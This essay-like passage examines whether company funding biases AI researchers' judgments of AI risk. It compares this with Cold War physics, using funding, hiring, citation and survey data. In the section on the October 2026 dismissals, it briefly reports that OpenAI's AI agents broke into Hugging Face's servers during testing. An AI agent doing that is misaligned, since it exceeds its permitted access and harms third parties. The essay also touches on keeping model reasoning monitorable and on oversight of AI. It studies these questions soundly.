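Medicine has the most evidence on whether studies tend to favor their sponsors. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed it for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical studies. They found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors were 27 percent more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Yet the sponsored studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality, such as how patients were allocated to treatments.

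Companies may simply pay to test the products most likely to work. But they can also get good results from well-run trials by comparing their drug with a weak dose of a rival's, or by leaving the disappointing trials unpublished. None of this requires a researcher to misjudge anything. The sponsor influences which questions get answered, which is closer to Forman's argument about physics than to the charge of motivated reasoning.

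### How much of this applies to physicists

The experiments greatly weaken the claim that an interest would not affect how honest, intelligent people judge a danger. Business students showed a similar bias within an afternoon. But the students had a written case and a side to defend, while a physicist with a Navy contract usually was not told to defend anything. The auditors' experiment suggests that a duty to be impartial does not remove the bias, although its participants were still judging one particular client's accounts.

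A physicist who spent twenty years at Los Alamos had far longer than the students to get used to a comfortable belief, but also far longer to discover that it was wrong. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the belief can be tested. Physicists can test whether a warhead works, but they cannot run repeated trials of nuclear deterrence. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic argues that worldviews and values influence scientists most when they are working at the limits of their expertise. Estimating the chance of nuclear war is well past those limits for a physicist, so one should expect the most bias there, whether from money, politics or loyalty.

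The students also stood to gain personally, whereas a defense contract mostly paid for machines and assistants. This difference may matter less than it seems, because people can be biased without payment. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same football game, and each side counted more fouls by the other team. Loyalty to a laboratory could bias a physicist in much the same way.

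Physicists had much more to lose than course credit if they were wrong, since they would have to live through a nuclear war like everyone else. But this danger gave each of them little personal reason to judge it accurately, because a single physicist's opinion hardly changed the chance of a war, while it could easily affect his or her career and friendships.

In the lawsuit experiment, making people write down the arguments against their own side reduced their bias. In open science, critics supply some of those arguments. Secret weapons research had fewer outside critics, so a biased judgment there would probably have lasted longer than in an open field.

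To test this directly, researchers would need to follow physicists from before their first defense job and ask them the same questions about risk every few years. Even if those who joined weapons laboratories became less worried only after they arrived, researchers would still have to separate the effect of the laboratory's money from the effects of access to secret information and the influence of colleagues.

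## The case that AI researchers depend on companies in a similar way

Technology companies now play much the same role in artificial intelligence research that the armed services and the AEC played in postwar physics. They own the largest computers, hire most new PhDs in the field, and keep many of their results secret. People who draw the comparison worry that the companies decide what the field studies, and that researchers who rely on these companies will say less about the dangers of AI or come to see fewer dangers.

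The AEC is the closest match to an AI company, since it both built nuclear weapons and judged radiation safety. A company such as OpenAI builds AI models, employs people to study whether those models are dangerous, and decides how much of their findings to publish. Its researchers also depend on it more completely than most physicists depended on the AEC. A professor with a Navy contract still drew a salary from a university and usually had tenure, while a company researcher who falls out with the employer can lose their salary, computers and access to the models in one day.

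### Who owns the machines

Training a leading AI model takes more computing power than almost any university can afford. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies working alone made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, universities working alone made one, and companies and universities made five together. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba together accounted for 42. The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, partly for advancing the state of the art, so these figures describe leading models, not AI research as a whole.

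The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. The physics budgets that Forman studied took more than three years to double, and his argument relied on that kind of growth. The money for AI is private. Quartz (2026) puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, though much of that presumably goes to data centers and products rather than research.

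Accelerators existed to do physics, but AI companies also use their chips to earn money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes how serving customers, making models more capable, and making them safer compete for the same chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called its compute "a single, fungible pool" and said that demand has historically exceeded supply. Gan also reports that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Research and development can therefore take up most of a company's compute, but managers decide which research gets it.

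In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far, spread over four years, to research on keeping superhuman AI under control. Jan Leike, who helped lead that work, resigned in May 2024. *OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Leike said the team had been starved of resources, including the promised compute. If Leike was right, OpenAI limited how much anyone could learn about a danger, but it didn't change Leike's mind about that danger. This influence over the research agenda is harsher than what Kevles found at Stanford, where physicists got an accelerator that the military hardly needed.

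### Jobs and secrets

Companies also hire most new AI researchers. In 2024, 288 people with new AI doctorates from American and Canadian universities took jobs in industry, 145 in academia and 9 in government, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's report. Industry's share, 65 percent, was a little below the three quarters of AEC-supported physicists who took AEC jobs in 1953, but the AI figure covers the whole field rather than only students supported by one funder.

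The share of new doctorates going to industry has been falling since 2022, when it was 77 percent. Companies hired about as many as before, while the number going to academia nearly doubled. Stanford HAI thinks this undercuts the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. More researchers are now paid by someone other than a company, but a professor who wants to study the strongest models still has to work with systems that companies control.

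Those systems have become more secret. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made the code fully open for only four. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or how much data they trained them on. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities therefore find it increasingly hard to reproduce or contest what companies claim.

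Edward Lewis had a similar problem when he tried to estimate fallout doses from the AEC's incomplete published measurements. Outsiders today are better off in one respect, because anyone can question a released AI model and see how it behaves. But they can't examine how the company trained it or test unreleased models.

### Company money in published papers

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) measured company funding in nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using the funders named in the acknowledgments. Companies funded 4 percent of papers in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded 10 percent of papers on average, while public and nonprofit bodies funded 51 percent.

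Ten percent is far below the 96 or 98 percent that Forman found for defense agencies. But the method misses a good deal of company support, because employees who write a paper on company time may have no grant to acknowledge, and researchers sometimes forget to mention donated compute. The data also end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even so, the gap between 10 percent of papers and 92 percent of notable models is too wide to come from counting problems alone. Companies dominate the building of large systems far more than they do published research.

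| Funding acknowledged | Papers, 2018–2022 | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Company-funded papers had about twice the median citations of papers with other funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 percent of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding, but this exaggerates the difference because their measure sets a separate citation threshold for each group. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893.

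A company that pays for widely cited work can influence what other researchers do next without paying them. But companies also fund tools that everyone uses, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, and they recruit people who were already well known. Either practice would lead to high citation counts, which don't measure whether the researchers think AI is dangerous.

The paper's title also mentions "greater insularity," but the evidence for that is thin. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers at a rate only about 2 percentage points higher than papers in general did. The equivalent gap was larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded papers. Company-funded papers cited newer work than unfunded papers, but only by about three months on average.

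Gnewuch and Ruas also cite an older result that is more relevant to judgments of risk. In leading journals, 59 percent of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. The people assessing the harm often had ties to those who might be causing it, as the AEC's medical advisers did. The figure doesn't show that these authors were gentler on the companies, which could be tested by comparing their conclusions with those of authors without such ties.

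### How honest research can favor a company

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that a technology company can bias the evidence about its products without anyone faking a result. It can leave inconvenient studies unpublished, or pay for research that blames users rather than the product. It can also fund only scientists who already hold favorable views, without interfering in their work, which the paper calls "industrial selection." Each scientist stays honest, but those with favorable views publish more, win promotion and train more students, so the field's average opinion shifts even though nobody has changed their mind.

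Their best example of bias in study design comes from Meta, which owns Facebook. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted a result as real if chance would produce it less than 10 percent of the time. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 election, by Meta and outside collaborators, used a stricter test that adjusted for the number of outcomes examined. In one study, people who left Facebook voted for Trump 2.6 percent less. After the adjustment, the result had a significance value of 0.076, so the study treated the effect as unproven, though that value would have met the 0.1 standard used for well-being. The stricter test is good practice when a study examines many outcomes, so the lenient one may be the mistake, but using different standards made benefits easier to find than harms.

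Four Meta employees have also told Congress that the company's lawyers advised researchers not to collect certain data about children who used its virtual reality products. They said Meta had also deleted evidence of harm, and Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the employees are right about the lawyers, Meta went further than the Navy did with oceanography. The Navy had no reason to pay for studies of marine life, whereas Meta's lawyers would have been steering researchers away from a hazard that somebody already suspected.

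Most of this evidence concerns social media, so it shows what companies can do more than what AI companies have done. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' main example from AI is Timnit Gebru, whom they say Google fired for refusing to retract a paper on the problems of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Gebru still had doubts while working at Google, so the case is about what researchers can say rather than what they believe.

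### Silicon Valley's version of the arms controllers

Wilson has tentatively suggested the comparison with AI. He told the Harvard Gazette he suspects that Silicon Valley, along with the missile companies, now supplies some of the most influential "R&D elites," his term for advisers who always favor more weapons research. He also said that many of the arrangements in his book were hidden at the time, so it may take a future historian to find out what is happening now.

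J. Nathan Matias, who researches technology independently of the industry, went much further in his August 2026 essay on Wilson's book. He listed things in the book that could apply to AI, including technologists who argue that only more research on dangerous systems can protect society, and scientists who keep their investments and consulting secret. He also compared the word "stability" in nuclear strategy with "safety" and "alignment" in AI, where alignment roughly means getting an AI system to do what people intend. He thinks insiders who can define such words can steer policy to their own advantage.

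Parts of the list also apply to AI. An AI company that says it must build powerful models to learn how to make them safe is making an argument much like the one for researching missile defenses. But Wilson's advisers recommended development without deployment, while AI companies make their money by deploying what they develop.

Matias also suspects that rich and famous insiders who warn of an AI apocalypse may be overstating the danger for money, in the hope of creating something like the military-industrial complex, with the job security it brought. Calabrese made a similar accusation against the geneticists who warned about fallout. Critics of the physicists made the opposite accusation, that they said too little about danger because of their patrons.

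Both charges could be true of different people, but together they are hard to test, because alarm and calm would each count as evidence of a financial motive. A narrower version would be easier to check by comparing what company-funded and independent researchers publish. If company money biases researchers in the way Matias describes, those who take it should emphasize distant catastrophes, which call for more research, and neglect current harms, which call for regulation. Matias also applies the suspicion to himself, admitting that when independent scientists like him call for outside evaluation of AI, they are also arguing for jobs for people like themselves.

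### Nondisclosure terms

Scientists at technology companies generally sign broad nondisclosure agreements and need permission to publish, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024), but a company hotline does not help an employee who wants to warn the public.

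Like secrecy law in physics, these contracts can keep worried people from describing a danger they know about. Companies also have ordinary reasons to protect trade secrets, so a nondisclosure agreement isn't evidence that a company is hiding a danger. If the agreements rather than the money keep people quiet, professors who take company grants without signing one should speak about as freely as professors who take no company money.

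### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager.

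OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also spoke of a pattern of violations but gave no details, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

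The three answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate account of each case:

- **Korbak** was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He said elsewhere that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR.
- **Balesni** had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.
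- **Jasmine Wang** had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she had asked for the access to end, that the company's technical staff failed to remove it, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

The fired OpenAI employees also denied leaking information to the press. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they called the stated reasons for firing them pretexts, and that OpenAI denied this and said it had not abandoned its safety commitments.

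The two sides may disagree more about what the rules allowed than about what happened. Korbak and colleagues concede that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was going on, so an employer could sincerely see a violation in what an employee considered normal practice. Outsiders can't tell which is right without the evidence, which OpenAI has not published.

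The case is poor evidence that company salaries make people less worried about AI. All three were on OpenAI's payroll and still thought AI models were becoming dangerously hard to monitor. Two of them had worked closely on an investigation that OpenAI itself had commissioned and that was embarrassing for the company.

The case is more relevant to whether employees speak freely. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They had a grievance, and nobody has measured how the remaining staff reacted. But the firings could make staff afraid even if OpenAI was right about every violation, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong have reason to avoid anything similar. Lewis Strauss expected the Fuchs case to make physicists careful in much the same way, although hardly any of them had done what Fuchs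 did.

OpenAI's staff also have fewer formal protections than Oppenheimer had. However unfair his hearing was, he received written charges and could answer them with his own lawyer. Korbak says he met with OpenAI's head of safety, and then a guard took his badge and walked him out.

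## The case against the comparison, and what surveys of AI researchers show

Many of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies' own employees and chief executives. If company money kept researchers quiet about danger, those warnings should come from people the companies don't pay. It is hard to picture Lewis Strauss asking Congress for a law that could block the AEC's bomb tests, but the head of Anthropic has asked for something similar.

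### Warnings from inside the companies

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow this down. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signers that day and counted 1,134, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

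Signing the letter took less courage than one might think. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers did not ask any company to slow down yet, and thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Even so, 267 of the signers withheld their names, so some apparently still saw a risk in signing, whether from employers, colleagues or strangers online.

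The letter may also be milder than what some signers believe. thezvi, who supports it, thinks its vagueness about the risks was deliberate and helped attract signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, complained that the signers called a good future "not guaranteed" when experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or over 90 percent. Some signers were blunter in their own comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now "kind of" wished they were harder, which is much the way Bethe felt while designing the hydrogen bomb.

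It is also unclear how typical the signers are. thezvi quotes a count that puts them at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's headcount on LinkedIn, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of that of Google's AI division. In 1985, by contrast, more than half the faculty in the top physics departments pledged to refuse missile-defense money. The comparison is unfair to the AI researchers, since the physicists had six months to sign and the headcounts presumably include salespeople and recruiters. Even so, a company can employ several hundred alarmed people when most of its staff are not alarmed.

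Another letter is better evidence that employees will oppose their employers. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the kind of arrangement Anthropic had rejected, so the signers were opposing business their employers wanted.

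Executives have since asked for more than the July letter did. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to govern the most advanced AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists the law's main parts: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. The same day, OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

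VandeHei and Allen also report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Businesses usually fight limits on what they may sell, so the columnists think we should perhaps believe companies that plead for them.

### What companies might gain from alarm

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that big companies can absorb but small ones cannot. A rule that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Google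 and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a certification process would require.

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that, before the plan, Sacks had accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering." Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, called the attack perplexing and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Vice President Vance likewise suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

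Whether Sacks is right depends a lot on which models a law would cover. If it applied only to the most powerful ones, most start-ups would never have to comply, and the 60-to-90-day wait would hold back Anthropic itself. But a speed limit could also help whichever company is ahead when it takes effect, because rivals would find it harder to catch up. Sacks also has a stake in the outcome, since he is a venture capitalist and investors in start-ups generally do better when rules are light.

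Alarm might also work as advertising, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is telling customers and investors that the model is very capable. This explanation fits vague talk about future superintelligence better than it fits the July break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in did show that OpenAI's agents were skilled at hacking, but few companies would choose to advertise with an intrusion that Hugging Face had reported to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

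Matias offers a reason to distrust mild criticism in particular. His list of things from Wilson's book that might apply to AI includes the whistleblower, whose heroic status sometimes lets insiders "keep profiting from industries that they mildly critique in public." That description fits a signer of "Pacing the Frontier" uncomfortably well, but it would be unfair to someone like Carroll, who raised the possibility of banning the work he is paid to do.

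Actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity than essays. Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed some releases and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause training. These delays were costly but short, and OpenAI might have had to stop anyway to find out what had gone wrong.

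### Bias in either direction

An AI company has reasons both to play down danger and to play it up. Fear may put off customers and lead legislators to impose bans. Politicians can also tire of warnings. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. But a company that seems careful may find it easier to hire. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Safety researchers have a more personal reason to sound worried, since few companies would pay for their work if nobody thought AI was dangerous.

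Anyone who shows that a person has an interest in the answer must therefore also measure which way that interest biased their judgment, and the direction may differ from question to question. During the Cold War, the AEC played down the danger of its own tests, while physicists spread an inflated figure about Soviet scientific training that was good for their budgets. Overestimating the Soviet Union was consistent with underestimating the danger of American tests.

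Something similar might be happening in AI. Amodei thinks the risks are serious enough to justify a law, but he also believes his company can build AI safely, that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not get there first. All of this could be true, but we would also expect these beliefs from someone who is honestly alarmed about a technology and biased about his own part in it. Bethe reasoned similarly once he thought the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. To detect this kind of bias, one would have to ask people about their own employer separately from the rest of the industry.

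### What AI researchers say in surveys

The usual baseline is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent.

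In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London analyzed answers from 4,260 researchers, of whom 3,718 wrote down what worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent of these named an existential risk such as extinction, while 11 percent named malicious use, 10 percent misuse and 9 percent misinformation. These results are compatible with those of the 2023 survey, which asked a different question. A researcher can give extinction a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are already happening. Asked to weigh AI as a whole, 54 percent saw more benefits than risks, 33 percent saw them as about equal and 9 percent saw more risks, according to Tech Brew (2025).

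O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organization concerned with existential risk ran the 2023 survey and framed its questions accordingly. The objection is reasonable, but their own survey comes from a center for responsible innovation, whose staff presumably also have views on which dangers deserve attention.

Very few surveys make the comparison that matters here, between researchers in companies and researchers in universities. The London survey does so for some questions. Researchers in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as the dependence claim predicts. Almost none of them named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2 percent of university researchers. But 9 percent of them named job losses, compared with 7 percent of others, and 7 percent named hype, compared with 4 percent of others. Since AI companies profit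 from both automation and hype, the dependence claim predicts the opposite of these last two differences.

The question about training data is probably the best test, because the companies have so much money at stake. They train their models on huge amounts of other people's writing and pictures, and would have to pay for much of it if the law required consent. Yet 43 percent of industry researchers said companies should need the creator's explicit permission, only slightly fewer than the 47 percent in universities. Most researchers in the survey also thought that industry had too much say over what AI research is about, whereas Forman's physicists supposedly did not notice that their patron was setting the agenda.

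Field asked more directly about catastrophe but had only 111 respondents. They rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings.

| Statement | Safety researchers | University researchers | Industry researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
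| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry researchers were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but also slightly less confident about turning AI off and slightly more favorable to safety work. These differences are weak evidence, because Field's percentages imply that only about 14 respondents worked in industry. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the top row about two times in five.

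The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is far larger, and it is hard to explain by chance even with so few people. In the fallout dispute, too, specialty predicted opinion better than employer did. But most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship program, which Field also belonged to, and people generally take up AI safety because they are already worried.

The low response rates are also a problem. About 7.6 percent of the people the London team emailed started its survey and only 5.3 percent finished it, while about 10 percent answered Field's. If half of all industry researchers were worried, and 9 percent of the worried ones replied but only 6 percent of the calm ones, a survey would find that 60 percent were worried. An error of that size could easily hide a difference between employers or create a false one.

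The surveys are also getting old. O'Donovan and colleagues did their fieldwork in June and July 2024, before AI models that reason at length were available and two years before the Hugging Face break-in. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a newer survey of 272 experts from industry, universities, government and civil society. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that these experts gave at least a 10 percent chance to catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. It would be worth breaking this figure down by employer, although people who qualify as experts on AI harms are not a random sample of AI researchers.

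### How AI differs from Cold War physics

An AI researcher who falls out with one company can often go to a competitor. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that his safety team had been given too little computing power, and signed the July letter as an employee of Anthropic. Changing jobs offered the physicist Edward Condon less protection, because his enemies in Washington could make trouble for him almost wherever he went.

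Competition for staff may even spread caution. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. His account should be discounted somewhat because he is describing his own company's strategy, but the mechanism is plausible. The postwar agencies also sometimes competed for physicists, though they all answered to the same president.

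Moving to another company does not help someone who thinks that nobody should be building these systems, however, since every large AI company builds them. Competition also makes it harder for a worried company to act alone, because it may lose ground to less careful companies if it slows down. The signers of the July letter gave this as a reason to involve the government. Physicists who wanted to hold back the hydrogen bomb heard much the same argument about the Soviet Union.

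Companies can't punish people as severely as the state could. A company can fire an employee or sue for breach of contract, but it can't summon a critic before Congress or bar every other employer from giving that person secret work. The government has, however, used its power against the companies themselves. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its AI be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and export controls forced it to suspend two models for several weeks. Employees who might once have worried about their own clearances may now worry that what they say will harm the company.

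Outsiders can also check some of what AI companies claim. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who get access similar to an employee's. Nobody outside the AEC had comparable access in the 1950s, when the agency could leave inconvenient periods out of its fallout data. But Anthropic made this commitment voluntarily, and evaluators who need a company's cooperation have more reason to stay on good terms with it than the auditors had to favor an imaginary client.

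A law could make evaluators more independent. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes a provision that would require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The state senate passed it in July. The house version of the bill does not include it, and the two chambers have until January 5, 2027, to agree.

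### A study that could separate selection from influence

Surveys of AI researchers, like those of toxicologists, can't separate selection from influence. The signing rates for the July letter can't either. Anthropic's rate was three times OpenAI's, but if Amodei is right about why people join, many of Anthropic's employees were probably already worried when they arrived.

A better study would start with doctoral students who have not yet taken a job, and ask them the same questions every year as they move between universities and companies. Suppose they estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe within twenty years, and the averages come out like this:

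| Group | Before the first job | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Joined a company | 10% | 8% |
| Stayed in a university | 15% | 17% |

The 5-point gap between the two groups before anyone started work reflects selection. The gap later grows to 9 points, and the additional 4 points estimate the jobs' effect, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

That assumption could easily fail, because people also change jobs when they change their minds. If someone grows worried and then quits a company, it will look as if the move made them worried. Surveying people frequently helps, since it shows whether the opinion or the job changed first. Layoffs would help even more, because when a company closes a whole team, the people on it don't leave because of their opinions.

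Researchers who leave companies could also show whether money or knowledge had made them calmer. Those who became calmer because they saw a company's safety work up close should stay fairly calm after leaving, while those who became calmer because their income depended on it should regain some of their worry. This test would be imperfect, since friendships and shares in the company might outlast the job, and it would require more than a single survey.

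The nearest existing example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), reports a poll of only 89 people, taken before and after an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and those who worked or studied in universities did not differ significantly from the rest. The respondents were members of a public audience rather than AI researchers, and none changed jobs, but the poll shows how to match the same person's answers over time.

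The questions would need as much care as the sample. Researchers should rate the danger from their own employer's models and from a competitor's, which would show whether they worry more about other companies' AI than their own. They should say separately how likely a harm is, whether the benefits justify the risk, and whether they would state these views in public. The survey should also include forecasts that can be checked soon, such as whether any company will report a serious security breach within a year. Comparing these forecasts with what happened would show whether company researchers are too calm, too alarmed or about right. A comparison with university researchers cannot show this, because the university researchers might be the ones who are wrong.

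Finding enough people would be hard. A single round would need about 250 people in each group to reliably detect a difference as small as Field's. Repeating the questions would reduce that number, but only 145 people with new AI doctorates from American and Canadian universities took academic jobs in 2024. If they responded at the same rate as the people invited to the London survey, only about 8 would finish the first round. The organizers would have to follow graduates from several years, pay them to keep answering, and promise not to show their answers to any employer.
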